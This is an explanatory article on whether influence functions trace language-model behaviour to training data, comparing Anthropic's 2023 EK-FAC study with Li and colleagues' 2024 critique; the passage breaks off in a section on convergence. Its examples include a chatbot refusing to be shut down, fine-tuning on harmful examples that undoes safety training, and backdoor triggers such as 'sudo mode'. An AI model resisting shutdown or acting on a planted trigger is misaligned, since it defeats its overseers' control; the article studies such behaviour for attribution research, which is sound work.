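# Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models? The 2024 Critique by Li and Colleagues

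## What do influence functions measure, and how did Anthropic apply them to language models?

An influence function estimates how much one training example contributed to what a trained model does. The method comes from robust statistics, where researchers in the 1970s used it to study whether single data points had an outsized effect on an analysis. Koh and Liang applied it to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). At the AI company Anthropic, Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied it to language models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). Li, Zhao and colleagues then reported in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that it performs poorly on language models in most settings. Whether the two results conflict depends on what the method computes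 and on the approximations each group used.

Suppose a chatbot refuses to consent to being shut down, and its developers want to know which training texts led to that answer. The direct test is to remove one text, retrain the model from scratch, and see whether the answer becomes less likely. This requires a separate training run for each text. According to Grosse and colleagues, a single pretraining run costs millions of dollars, and a pretraining corpus holds many millions of sequences. Influence functions estimate the result of this test from the existing model, without retraining it.

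### Deriving the score

Training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to reduce the average loss over N training examples. The loss measures how badly the model predicts an example; for a language model, it is the negative log-probability of the text. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases.

Koh and Liang start by giving one training example, z, a little extra weight ε:

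$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)$$

Setting ε to −1/N deletes the example, and setting it to 1/N adds a second copy.

The extra weight on z shifts the best parameters by some amount Δ. At the original optimum, the average gradient of the training loss is zero. The extra weight adds ε∇L(z), and the parameters move until the gradient of the original training loss cancels this term. For a small move, that gradient is HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes its curvature in every parameter direction. Setting HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0 gives Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z).

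What remains is to turn a shift in parameters into a change in behaviour. Call the prompt and response under investigation the query, q. Multiplying the shift by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss per unit of extra weight:

$$I(z,q) = -\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here, as in Li and colleagues' paper, a negative score marks a helpful example, since more weight on z lowers the query's loss. Grosse and colleagues track the log-probability of the response instead, so in their work a positive score means that the example makes the response more likely.

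The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss. If training stopped early, the average gradient is not zero and the terms above do not fully cancel. The derivation also assumes that the training loss is twice-differentiable and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which guarantees that H has an inverse. Large neural networks generally meet neither condition, because many different parameter settings fit the data about equally well and developers often stop before convergence to save money or avoid overfitting. Even when both conditions hold, the score only approximates the effect of deleting an example, because it is a first-order estimate and deletion is a finite change.

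### What the curvature does to a ranking

A model with two parameters illustrates why H matters. Suppose its Hessian H is diag(10, 1), so the training loss is ten times as curved along the first parameter as along the second. The query's gradient is (1, 1), training example A's is (3, 0), and training example B's is (0, 1).

Without the Hessian, the score is a plain gradient dot product, which Li and colleagues call "Hessian-free". A scores 3 and B scores 1, so A ranks first. Including the inverse Hessian, diag(0.1, 1), lowers A's score to 0.3 and leaves B's at 1, ignoring signs, so B ranks first. A pushes the parameters three times as hard as B, but in a direction where any movement quickly raises the loss on the rest of the training data, so the optimum barely shifts.

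Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points, and they show its effect on a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt. When they included it, many of the images that appeared harmful were 7s.

### Shortcuts for the inverse

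The Hessian of even the smallest model in the Anthropic study, which has 810 million parameters, has about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. But computing the score requires only the inverse-Hessian-vector product (iHVP), which is the inverse of H multiplied by the query's gradient. Once this vector is computed, scoring each training example takes one gradient and one dot product.

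Most recent work first replaces H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but treats those outputs as a linear function of the parameters. G therefore omits the curvature that comes from the network's nonlinearity, but it never has negative curvature, which removes one obstacle to inverting it.

Damping removes the other obstacle, flat directions, by adding a small positive number λ to every diagonal entry of the matrix so that no direction has zero curvature. This is equivalent to penalizing movement away from the current parameters. It also loses detail, because the damped matrix hardly distinguishes between directions whose curvature is well below λ.

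LiSSA approaches the iHVP by repeated small steps. Starting from r₀ = v, the query's gradient, it computes

$$r_j = v + \left(I - \alpha(G+\lambda I)\right) r_{j-1}$$

where α is a scaling factor that keeps the sequence from diverging, and αr_j approaches the iHVP. Stopping early discards the rest of the series, and the loss is uneven. In the two-parameter example, with α = 0.1 and no damping, the steep first coordinate is right from the start, while the flat second coordinate has reached only 0.69 of its true value of 1 after ten steps. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, point to earlier work showing that truncated LiSSA in effect adds extra damping. Each step costs at least as much as a gradient computation, accurate answers often take thousands of steps, and the whole procedure starts again for every new query.

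*DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the iteration. It writes each layer's curvature as an average over training examples, with one simple matrix per example built from that example's gradient. The correct procedure is to average these matrices, add damping and invert the result. DataInf instead inverts each damped matrix separately, using a closed formula, and averages the inverses. This generally gives a different answer. For the numbers 1 and 9, for example, the inverse of the average is 0.2, while the average of the inverses is about 0.56. Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the error that grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. They therefore recommend the method for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

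They checked this on RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough for the scores to be computed exactly, meaning with the damped formula, layer by layer, and without further approximation. DataInf's scores correlated better with the exact ones than those of LiSSA (run for ten iterations) or the gradient dot product, though its correlation generally fell as the added matrices grew. The comparison measures how well each method approximates the formula, but not whether the formula predicts what retraining would do.

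EK-FAC, the approximation used in the Anthropic study, fits a compact description of the curvature once per model and reuses it for every query. It ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer of M inputs and P outputs, it replaces the full curvature block with two small matrices, one describing how the inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at the outputs vary together. This assumes that the inputs and gradients vary independently of each other. With M = P = 1,000, the two matrices contain two million numbers, compared with a trillion in the full block. Their eigenvectors define a set of axes. EK-FAC keeps those axes and re-estimates the curvature along each one from the actual gradients, which partly corrects the error from the independence assumption but still leaves out correlations between different axes. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored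 Eigenbasis* (2018), which introduced the method to speed up network training, cautions that a closer fit to the curvature matrix does not guarantee a more accurate product with its inverse.

### Why retraining was not the standard

For simple models, influence functions closely predict how removing training examples changes the loss. Koh and Liang deleted handwritten digits from the training set of a logistic regression, retrained it, and found that the loss changed almost as predicted. For a convolutional network that had not converged, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86, although the network had only 2,616 parameters and they started each retraining run from the trained weights.

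Larger networks broke the agreement, and Bae and colleagues worked out where it goes. They split the difference between an influence estimate and retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap: retraining from random weights can end at a different solution from retraining that starts at the trained ones, and the formula describes only the neighbourhood of the trained weights.
- The proximity gap: damping holds the parameters near their present values, while retraining lets them go where they like.
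- The non-convergence gap: a model that had not finished training changes when it trains further, whether or not anyone deletes an example.
- The linearisation error, from replacing a curve with its tangent.
- The solver error, from computing the iHVP approximately.

Across their tasks, which included a small two-layer language model, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the mismatch. In the language model, non-convergence contributed the most. Bae and colleagues concluded that the estimates were accurate answers to a different question, and they wrote that question down as the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF:

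$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

Here θˢ stands for the weights at the end of training. The term Dᵢ, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the model's output on example i is from its output at θˢ, and the last term penalises moving the weights away from θˢ. The PBRF is the effect of reweighting one example while keeping the model close to its current outputs and weights. When ε is zero, θˢ is optimal by construction, so it doesn't matter whether training converged. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives −(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z), the damped Gauss-Newton formula. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore treats this formula as the exact influence for the PBRF, whereas older work treated it as a rough approximation to the effect of retraining.

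For a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, influence estimates correlated at −0.55 with retraining from scratch, 0.22 with retraining from the trained weights, and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, an image classifier, the figures were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. Rankings matched less reliably than these figures suggest. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, the rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52. Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 random examples per model, so individual values are quite noisy.

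There is a sound case for testing influence functions against the PBRF, because full retraining mixes the effect of one example with the effects of random initial weights and extra training. But this choice also makes the test easier to pass, since a method can match the PBRF almost perfectly and still be a poor guide to how a model would behave if it had never seen the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still introduces the PBRF by saying that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice, which is the problem that prompted the PBRF.

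### The Anthropic study

Grosse and colleagues studied four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Many of their queries came from conversations with an AI assistant, including the refusal to be shut down, but they measured the influence of pretraining data on the pretrained models. A high score therefore identifies a text that helped the model learn to produce a response before fine-tuning, but does not explain why the fine-tuned assistant chose that response over another. They computed influence only for the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's parameters.

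With EK-FAC, the iHVP took little compute. The bottleneck became the gradients of the training texts, since computing them for the whole corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. The group first tried TF-IDF, a standard search technique that scores documents by the distinctive words they share with a query, and kept the top 10,000 sequences. In a December 2023 talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) called this unworkable as the main search method because it favoured texts that shared words with the query and missed those related only in theme.

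The alternative was to scan unfiltered data for many queries at once. A training gradient does not depend on the query, so the group could compute it once and reuse it for as many queries as had vectors that fit together in memory. Compressing each vector to a low-rank form barely changed the scores and let the group hold about 50 at once. They estimated that, for most queries, scanning 5 million sequences would turn up as many highly influential texts as the word-based filter had. They generally scanned at least 10 million sequences, each 512 tokens long.

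To check the estimates, the group measured how well EK-FAC, LiSSA and the gradient dot product correlated with the PBRF. On five small regression and image datasets, they scored 500 random training points and averaged the correlations over ten test points. EK-FAC performed about as well as LiSSA on every dataset, and both beat the dot product. EK-FAC was also far faster than LiSSA for several queries. Grosse said the team had at first considered EK-FAC a naive baseline, too fast to be accurate.

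The same ordering held for the 810-million-parameter language model, on five queries. For one query about how economists measure inflation, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 sequences contained a relevant keyword, compared with 10 of the dot product's. This is decent evidence that curvature matters, but the evidence for language models is thin. The PBRF for the language model was itself an approximation, produced by a long optimisation run, and nobody ran the check on the three larger models. The validation also didn't include removing texts and retraining a language model.

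The most consistent finding was that the most influential training texts for larger models were related to the query in theme, while those for smaller models shared its words. For the shutdown query, the top sequences for the smallest model contained phrases such as "continue existing" in unrelated passages about church history and Israeli politics. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal seems lonely and is reluctant to part from the crew, and the second described a man nearly dying of thirst in a desert. For a school arithmetic problem about selling clips, the influential texts included a legal text about elevator clips for the smallest model and worked mathematical reasoning for the largest.

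Influence across languages also grew with model size. In the smallest model, English texts that influenced the English shutdown query had almost no influence on its Korean and Turkish translations. At 52 billion parameters, their influence on the translations was as strong as on the English query, according to Grosse.

The group filtered these examples, excluding sequences whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens because these often looked irrelevant. It left open whether such sequences reflected an error in the algorithm or real influence. In the arithmetic case, it showed the second-ranked text for the largest model. Crowdworkers judged most of the top sequences relevant, but a text can be relevant to a response without having caused it.

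Influence was also spread over many training sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the positive influence, depending on the query. Among eight queries that the group plotted for the largest model, no single sequence would have raised the response's probability by a factor of e, about 2.7. Anthropic's plain-language summary of the study, *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, describes this as a sign that the model was not reciting individual examples. Famous quotations were the exception. They were a useful control because the scan should return near-identical passages for them, and it did.

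The group found that influence depended on word order. They first noticed that texts influencing the completion "George Washington" nearly always mentioned the first president before the name. To test this, they invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured the influence of made-up training sentences. Reworded sentences kept their influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, influence fell sharply, and removing the rest of the sentence did not change it further, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. The same pattern appeared in translation. One set of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116 for an English-to-Mandarin query, but only 0.030 with the order reversed, close to the 0.020 of the Mandarin text alone.

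This finding has the best outside support. Grosse reported that other researchers had since fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements in one order and found that it did no better than chance when the order was reversed, a failure they named the "reversal curse". Influence functions had pointed to a real property of training before anyone tested for it that way. But this property is a general pattern, and detecting it does not show that the method can identify which of millions of texts is responsible for a particular output.

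Grosse and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They did not examine how well the PBRF captures the training effects they care about, and they expected the method to miss nonlinear ones, such as the formation of circuits that span several layers. They searched only part of the corpus and probably missed more influential texts. They also left fine-tuning for later work, warning that many parameter settings fit a small fine-tuning set, so the outcome depends heavily on which one the optimiser favours, and influence functions do not model that. Li and colleagues later tested models fine-tuned with LoRA, scoring the data with LiSSA, DataInf and the gradient dot product, but not with EK-FAC.

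## What did the 2024 paper test, and what did it find?

Li and colleagues tested whether influence scores can identify the fine-tuning examples that should matter most. They built small training sets with known categories, fine-tuned a chat model on each, and checked whether the top-ranked examples came from the same category as the query. In most settings, the scores did little better than a random ranking. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts, usually did far better.

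The paper was first posted as a preprint on 30 September 2024 and revised on 19 December 2024. It was published in November 2025 in Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a major language-processing conference, and the published abstract has the same conclusion as both preprints. The September version covers one model, Llama2-7b-chat. The December version adds Mistral-7b-instruct, a model of similar size, and changes some of the datasets. Neither preprint tests EK-FAC. Several results changed substantially between the two versions, so the figures below are dated where it matters.

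### Models, scores and metrics

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models using LoRA of rank 4 on the query and value matrices in each attention layer. In Llama2-7b, which has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers, the added matrices have about 2.1 million trainable parameters, compared with 7 billion parameters in the original model. Training ran for up to 25 passes over the data in batches of 32, and stopped early if the validation loss rose three times in a row. The smallest dataset had 40 examples, so training on it took at most about 50 updates.

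They then ranked the training examples for each query in four ways:

- DataInf, with the settings its developers recommend.
- LiSSA, stopped after ten iterations.
- The gradient dot product.
- RepSim, which takes the vector that the final layer produces at the last token and ranks training examples by how similar their vectors are to the query's.

Li and colleagues set the damping term λ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer, following Grosse and colleagues. RepSim needs no damping because it uses neither gradients nor curvature. It also doesn't predict what would happen if an example were missing from the training set, so it is a baseline for finding related examples rather than another estimate of influence.

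The paper has two metrics. Accuracy is the share of queries for which the single top-ranked training example belongs to the right category. Coverage looks further down the list. If the right category has c training examples, coverage is the share of the top c places that they fill:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of right-category examples in the top } c}{c}$$

A perfect ranking scores 100 percent on both. If c of the N examples belong to the right category, a random ranking scores c/N on both, on average, because each place in the list has a c/N chance of holding one of them. This baseline differs greatly between tasks. Coverage of 50 percent is no better than chance when half the data belongs to the right category, but it is five times the chance level when a tenth does.

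The table gives the September results for Llama2-7b-chat. Each cell shows accuracy, then coverage, in percent. The random column follows from the category sizes.

| Task | Random | DataInf | LiSSA | Dot product | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, small mix | 50 | 5.0 / 46.0 | 30.0 / 49.3 | 37.5 / 48.6 | 100 / 93.5 |
| Harmful data, large mix | 7.7 | 11.9 / 4.4 | 34.6 / 6.7 | 24.6 / 5.5 | 91.2 / 76.4 |
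| Grammars | 10 | 16.0 / 10.5 | 10.0 / 9.9 | 13.0 / 10.4 | 100 / 64.5 |
| MathQA | 10 | 38.0 / 43.0 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 20.0 / 21.7 | 100 / 90.0 |
| HarmfulCheck | 50 | 78.0 / 59.1 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 46.3 / 52.4 | 100 / 91.2 |
| Backdoor, one trigger | 50 | 94.0 / 60.9 | 53.0 / 49.8 | 78.0 / 63.7 | 100 / 99.4 |
| Backdoor, three triggers | 25 | 52.0 / 35.2 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 37.0 / 35.3 | 96.0 / 57.4 |
| Backdoor, five triggers | 16.7 | 36.0 / 23.3 | 16.3 / 16.6 | 37.7 / 23.1 | 90.3 / 40.5 |

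LiSSA's coverage is within one percentage point of a random ranking's in all eight rows. DataInf and the dot product clearly beat chance on MathQA and the backdoor tasks, but barely or not at all on the harmful-data mixes and Grammars.

### Finding harmful examples

Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo a chat model's safety training. To reproduce this, Li and colleagues took 20 requests for help with crimes from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts. They used TinyLlama, a small model without safety training, to write compliant answers. They mixed these examples with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, fine-tuned Llama2 on the mixture, and gave it harmful requests it had not seen in training. For each harmful answer, they tested whether the ranking method could find the 20 harmful training examples.

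This task has the best-supported ground truth in the paper, because Li and colleagues also trained on each group separately. The original Llama2 complied with 0.24 percent of the harmful requests. Compliance was 0.48 percent after fine-tuning on the benign examples alone, 90.95 percent after the harmful examples alone, and 90.48 percent after the mixture. The harmful examples together therefore caused the change, but the comparison doesn't show which of the 20 mattered or how much each contributed.

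None of the influence methods picked out the harmful examples. In the small mix, half of the 40 training examples were harmful, so the methods' coverage of 46 to 49 percent was about what a random ordering would give. For one query about a financial crime, RepSim's top match was another request for help with a crime, DataInf's was advice on recycling paper, and the top match for both LiSSA and the dot product was an explanation of linear regression.

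The December version has three mixtures, in which harmful examples make up 50, 25 and 8 percent of the data. The text gives the number of benign examples as 20, 120 and 240, but the results table gives 20, 60 and 230, and only the table's numbers produce a 25 percent mixture. At 8 percent, the influence methods covered 10 to 14 percent of the harmful examples, which is only just above chance and of little use for cleaning a dataset.

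Their accuracy on Llama2 at this mixture was lower still, between 0.1 and 7.3 percent, below the 8 percent a random ranking would score. In September, with almost the same mixture, it had been between 11.9 and 34.6 percent. Accuracy in this task depends on a handful of training examples, however many queries there are, because every query is a harmful request and the right answer is always the same group of 20 examples. If one benign example has a very large gradient and ranks first for most queries, accuracy falls almost to zero, while coverage hardly changes. So the below-random figures from December don't establish that influence functions tend to rank harmful examples below benign ones.

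Another possible cause is that the ranking ignored the sign of the score. Li and colleagues write that a larger absolute value marks a more influential example. If they ranked examples by absolute value, benign examples that pushed the model strongly away from harmful answers would also appear near the top. The metric would count these examples as errors even though they were influential.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same four researchers, supports the explanation from gradient size. It repeated the harmful-data task with more methods, again without EK-FAC. With TracIn, which scores examples using gradient dot products, 3.5 percent of the ten top-ranked examples on Llama2-7b were harmful. A version that normalises the gradients layer by layer raised this to 63.5 percent. The gradients therefore contained the information needed to find many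 of the harmful examples, but the plain dot product obscured it. Normalising helped much less in a backdoor task, where the share rose from 3.8 to 12.4 percent.

RepSim can miss most of the harmful examples even when its accuracy is high. In the December version, its accuracy at the 8 percent mixture stayed above 95 percent, but its coverage fell to 51.3 percent on one model and 16.1 percent on a second. The top match was nearly always harmful, but on the second model most of the harmful examples ranked below the top 20. Deleting the 20 highest-ranked examples there would remove about three harmful ones and leave 17 in place. The influence methods would have removed two or three.

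### Matching queries to their class

The class-attribution task tests whether a query can be traced back to training examples of the same class. The Grammars dataset has ten classes of sentence transformation, such as reversing the word order or removing all the vowels. MathQA has ten classes of arithmetic word problem, each written from a template in which only the numbers change. Both datasets have 90 training examples and ten test queries per class, so a random ranking scores 10 percent. The September version of the paper also includes HarmfulCheck, where the model learns to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The December version replaces HarmfulCheck with Emotion, which has five classes and a random baseline of 20 percent.

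On Grammars, the September results are close to chance. DataInf's accuracy was 16 percent, while a random ranking would get about 10 percent. In December the influence methods covered 12 to 28 percent of the class, so even the best method missed most of it, though it reached nearly three times chance.

On MathQA, by contrast, the three methods covered 10, 21.7 and 43 percent in September and 68 to 85 percent in December, against a 10 percent baseline both times. The December results are a success, and they fit badly with the abstract's statement that influence functions "consistently perform poorly in most settings". The templates probably help, because two problems about leftover pizza slices share nearly all their words and the same reasoning, whereas two sentences with their vowels removed may have little else in common. But the templates were there in September too, so they don't explain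 the improvement by themselves. At least on this dataset, the outcome seems to depend heavily on details of the implementation.

LiSSA's September figures suggest the same thing. It scored exactly 10.0 percent on both metrics for MathQA and 50.0 percent on both for HarmfulCheck. A ranking that ignored the query would produce these values. The test sets contain equally many queries from each class, so if every query received the same list, the top example would match one query in ten on MathQA and one in two on HarmfulCheck, and coverage would average out to the same numbers. Independent random rankings would land near these values but would rarely match all four exactly. Most likely, LiSSA's scores depended on the training example and hardly at all on the query. That would be a numerical failure, and it would not show whether a correctly computed influence score can separate pizza problems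 from garden problems.

### Finding a shared backdoor trigger

A backdoor is a phrase that switches a model into unwanted behaviour. Li and colleagues trained Llama2 to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with a trigger such as "sudo mode". Each dataset contained one, three or five triggers, with a separate set of examples for each trigger, plus a set of requests without a trigger that the model should refuse. Given a query with a trigger, the method had to find the training examples with the same trigger.

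DataInf's accuracy was 94 percent with one trigger, 52 percent with three and 36 percent with five. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that influence functions become less effective as the number of triggers grows. But the accuracy of a random ranking also falls, from 50 percent to 25 and then 16.7 percent. DataInf's accuracy was 1.9 times chance with one trigger, 2.1 times with three and 2.2 times with five. These ratios are not strictly comparable, because the highest possible ratio with one trigger is 2, but they don't support the idea of a decline.

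Every method looks worse when measured by coverage. DataInf and the dot product stayed between 1.2 and 1.4 times chance. RepSim found 99.4 percent of the matching examples with one trigger but only 40.5 percent with five, which is still 2.4 times chance. RepSim had an easy cue, since several triggers came with their own opening words in the response, such as "Okey!" or "Sure daddy!".

### What the retraining check can establish

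The results so far all rely on category labels. The December version adds a more direct check. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models again on the subsets the methods had selected, to test whether those examples are enough to teach the behaviour.

An influence score instead estimates how the query's loss would change if one example counted slightly more or less while the rest of the training set stayed the same. The two can disagree when examples are redundant. Suppose any five of the 20 harmful examples would be enough to break the model's safety training. Removing one would then change almost nothing, so each would have little influence, even though a model trained on a handful of them would comply with harmful requests. A method that picks near-copies of the query could do well in this check but poorly predict the effect of deletion. A closer test would remove the selected examples, retrain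 on the rest, and compare the result with removing the same number at random.

### Where the two studies conflict

Li and colleagues tested influence functions in a very different setting from Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic. The Anthropic group searched millions of sequences of pretraining text and traced influence through the multilayer perceptron layers. Li and colleagues ranked between 40 and roughly 1,500 fine-tuning examples and traced influence through the small matrices added to the attention layers, so the two analyses share no parameters.

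The approximations also differ, so a poor result from LiSSA is no evidence about EK-FAC. It isn't much evidence about LiSSA run to completion either, because the test used ten steps and accurate results often take thousands.

The two studies differ even more in how they measured success. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the PBRF, while Li and colleagues checked whether the top examples shared a label with the query. Scores could pass either test and fail the other. Whether a shared label is a fair standard is a separate dispute. Li and colleagues' accuracy metric also considers only the top-ranked example, although Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many.

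The two papers also differ in their theory. Li and colleagues justify applying the classical formula to language models by saying that cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is strongly convex. But the formula requires convexity in the model's parameters, and cross-entropy is convex only in the model's outputs. Grosse and colleagues adopted the PBRF partly for that reason.

Most of the empirical claims are therefore compatible. EK-FAC may approximate the PBRF well in a pretrained model while DataInf and a short run of LiSSA fail to find harmful examples in a LoRA fine-tuning set.

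The conflict is in the broader conclusions. Li and colleagues write that earlier successes probably came from "special case studies rather than accurate Hessian computations". The point about case studies has some merit, because the thematic matches in the Anthropic study, such as the lonely computer returned for the shutdown query, are selected examples, and the group did not check whether a representation-based search would have found equally good ones. But the claim about the Hessian contradicts the PBRF check on the 810-million-parameter model, where including the curvature improved the estimate. In the September experiments, the dot product had higher coverage than LiSSA in six of the eight settings, but this doesn't show that curvature is useless, because the LiSSA ranking barely changed from query to query.

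## Do the paper's three explanations hold?

Li and colleagues give three reasons for the poor scores: errors in approximating the iHVP, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and a definition of influence based on changes in parameters rather than behaviour. Their mathematical argument for the first is wrong, although approximation error probably did hurt their LiSSA results. Convergence is a real problem for the classical formula, but their experiment doesn't show that it caused the low scores. Their measurement can't support the third reason, but later work partly supports a better version of that objection.

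### Does damping erase the curvature?

Theorem 1 in the paper concerns the damped Hessian, H + λI. It applies when H has low rank, meaning that the loss curves in only a few directions and is flat in all the others. In that case, the theorem states, the inverse is close to I/λ, with an error of about

$$\left\lVert (H+\lambda I)^{-1} - \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I \right\rVert \approx \frac{\lVert H\rVert}{\lambda^2}$$

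Multiplying a gradient by I/λ only rescales it. If the theorem held, every influence score would be a gradient dot product times a constant, and the computationally intensive part of the calculation would be unnecessary. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be why the two kinds of method gave similar results.

The proof expands the inverse as a series,

$$\left(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}H\right)^{-1} = I - \tfrac{1}{\lambda}H + \left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}H\right)^2 - \cdots$$

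and drops everything after the second term. This series converges only if the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in the steepest direction, is below λ. Low rank doesn't ensure that. It limits how many directions curve, but not how sharply they do so.

The exact error needs no series. Along a direction with curvature h, the damped inverse is 1/(h + λ), and the theorem puts 1/λ in its place. The difference is

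$$\frac{1}{\lambda} - \frac{1}{h+\lambda} = \frac{h}{\lambda(h+\lambda)}$$

For h = 10 and λ = 0.1, the actual error is 9.9, nearly as large as 1/λ = 10. The theorem's formula gives an error of 1,000. So the approximation fails badly in this direction, and the formula for its error fails too.

The theorem is right in the flat directions, where the damped inverse is exactly 1/λ, but those directions barely affect the score. With cross-entropy loss and the Gauss-Newton Hessian, training gradients have no component in them. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, measured the flat component of query gradients in a small regression network and found that it was tiny.

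The experiments set λ to a tenth of the average eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue is at least as big as the average, so it is at least ten times λ, and the series in the proof can never converge. The gap is larger when the Hessian has low rank. If 1 percent of the directions carry all the curvature, the eigenvalues in those directions average 1,000 times λ. The paper illustrates the theorem with simulated random matrices and λ = 0.1, not with the Hessian of a fine-tuned model.

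Heavy damping can still do what the theorem describes. In the earlier two-parameter example, the curvatures are 10 and 1, and A ranks first by the dot product but B ranks first once the inverse Hessian is included. With damping, A scores 3/(10 + λ) and B scores 1/(1 + λ), ignoring signs:

| λ | A | B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | B |
| 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.65 | B |
| 3.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | tie |
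| 100 | 0.027 | 0.010 | A |

At λ = 100 the curvature has almost no effect, and A returns to first place. The rule used in the experiments sets λ to a tenth of the average of 10 and 1, which is 0.55, and B stays first.

### Ten steps of LiSSA

Something else must then explain why LiSSA and the dot product agree so closely. In the December version of the paper, their coverage differs by at most 0.1 percentage points in 14 of 18 comparisons.

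The likeliest cause is that LiSSA stopped after ten iterations. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) gives a closed form for the damped series cut off after T terms. With α as the scaling factor, it is

$$S_T = (H+\lambda I)^{-1}\left(I - \left(I - \alpha(H+\lambda I)\right)^T\right)$$

Ten LiSSA iterations give T = 11, because the starting vector counts as a term. If α(h + λ) is very small in every direction, S_T is close to 11α throughout, so LiSSA returns roughly the query's gradient times a constant. In the two-parameter example, with α = 0.001 and no damping, ten iterations give A 0.031 and B 0.011, close to the dot product's ratio of 3 to 1. With α = 0.1, ten iterations kept B ahead of A.

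If damping had swamped the curvature, DataInf and a fully converged LiSSA would both reduce to gradients divided by λ, so they would agree. Instead, LiSSA agrees with the dot product, and DataInf often agrees with neither. On Grammars with Llama2, DataInf was 39 percent accurate, compared with 15 percent for LiSSA and 14 percent for the dot product. LiSSA's series stopping too soon explains this pattern better than Theorem 1 does.

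The explanation remains an inference, because Li and colleagues report the number of iterations but not α. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) notes that users of LiSSA had little guidance on choosing either. If α is too large, the series instead grows without limit along the steepest direction, so every query ends up with nearly the same vector and much the same ranking. That could explain the September results, in which LiSSA's rankings seemed hardly to depend on the query.

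Li and colleagues go too far in calling these errors "inevitable" at the scale of language models. The code released with *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products* runs LiSSA on 7-billion-parameter models using four GPUs. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) uses EK-FAC to rescale the problem before iterating, which cut the number of steps to a few hundred in its experiments.

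### Does better curvature help?

A more accurate iHVP is worth the extra computation only if it improves attribution. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested whether it does on small fully connected networks and 1,617 training images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For each setting, they drew 100 random subsets, each containing half the training data, and trained 50 networks on each subset with different random seeds. They measured how well the influence scores predicted the ranking of the subsets by their average effect on a query.

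They compared five versions of the curvature, each cruder than the last: the exact Hessian, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the Gauss-Newton Hessian without interactions between layers, EK-FAC, and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the corrected eigenvalues. Attribution generally got worse in that order, though the exact Hessian and the full Gauss-Newton Hessian performed similarly.

The size of an approximation error was a poor predictor of how much it reduced attribution quality. After 10 passes through the data, replacing the exact Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix introduced 3.5 percent of the total approximation error but caused 72 percent of the total loss in attribution quality. After 1,000 passes, the same step caused only 5 percent of the loss, and ignoring interactions between layers caused the most, 47 percent. At 10 passes, EK-FAC also did slightly better than the more exact matrix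 it approximates.

These results support Li and colleagues' claim that poor approximations damage influence scores. But the damage arises because the curvature matters, which contradicts Theorem 1's implication that it hardly does. It is unclear how far this carries over to language models, because Hong and colleagues tested no transformers and the gaps between methods narrowed as training converged. They also discarded very small eigenvalues instead of using damping, so their experiment can't show how much curvature remains after damping in a LoRA fine-tune.

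### Convergence

Li and colleagues tested whether incomplete convergence explained the poor scores by saving checkpoints during fine-tuning and recomputing the rankings at each one. RepSim stayed accurate as training went on. DataInf and the dot product remained inaccurate and unstable, and their accuracy rose and fell together. Li and colleagues suggest two causes. Late in training, gradients may no longer point consistently toward a minimum, and the loss may have several minima, which makes convergence hard to judge.

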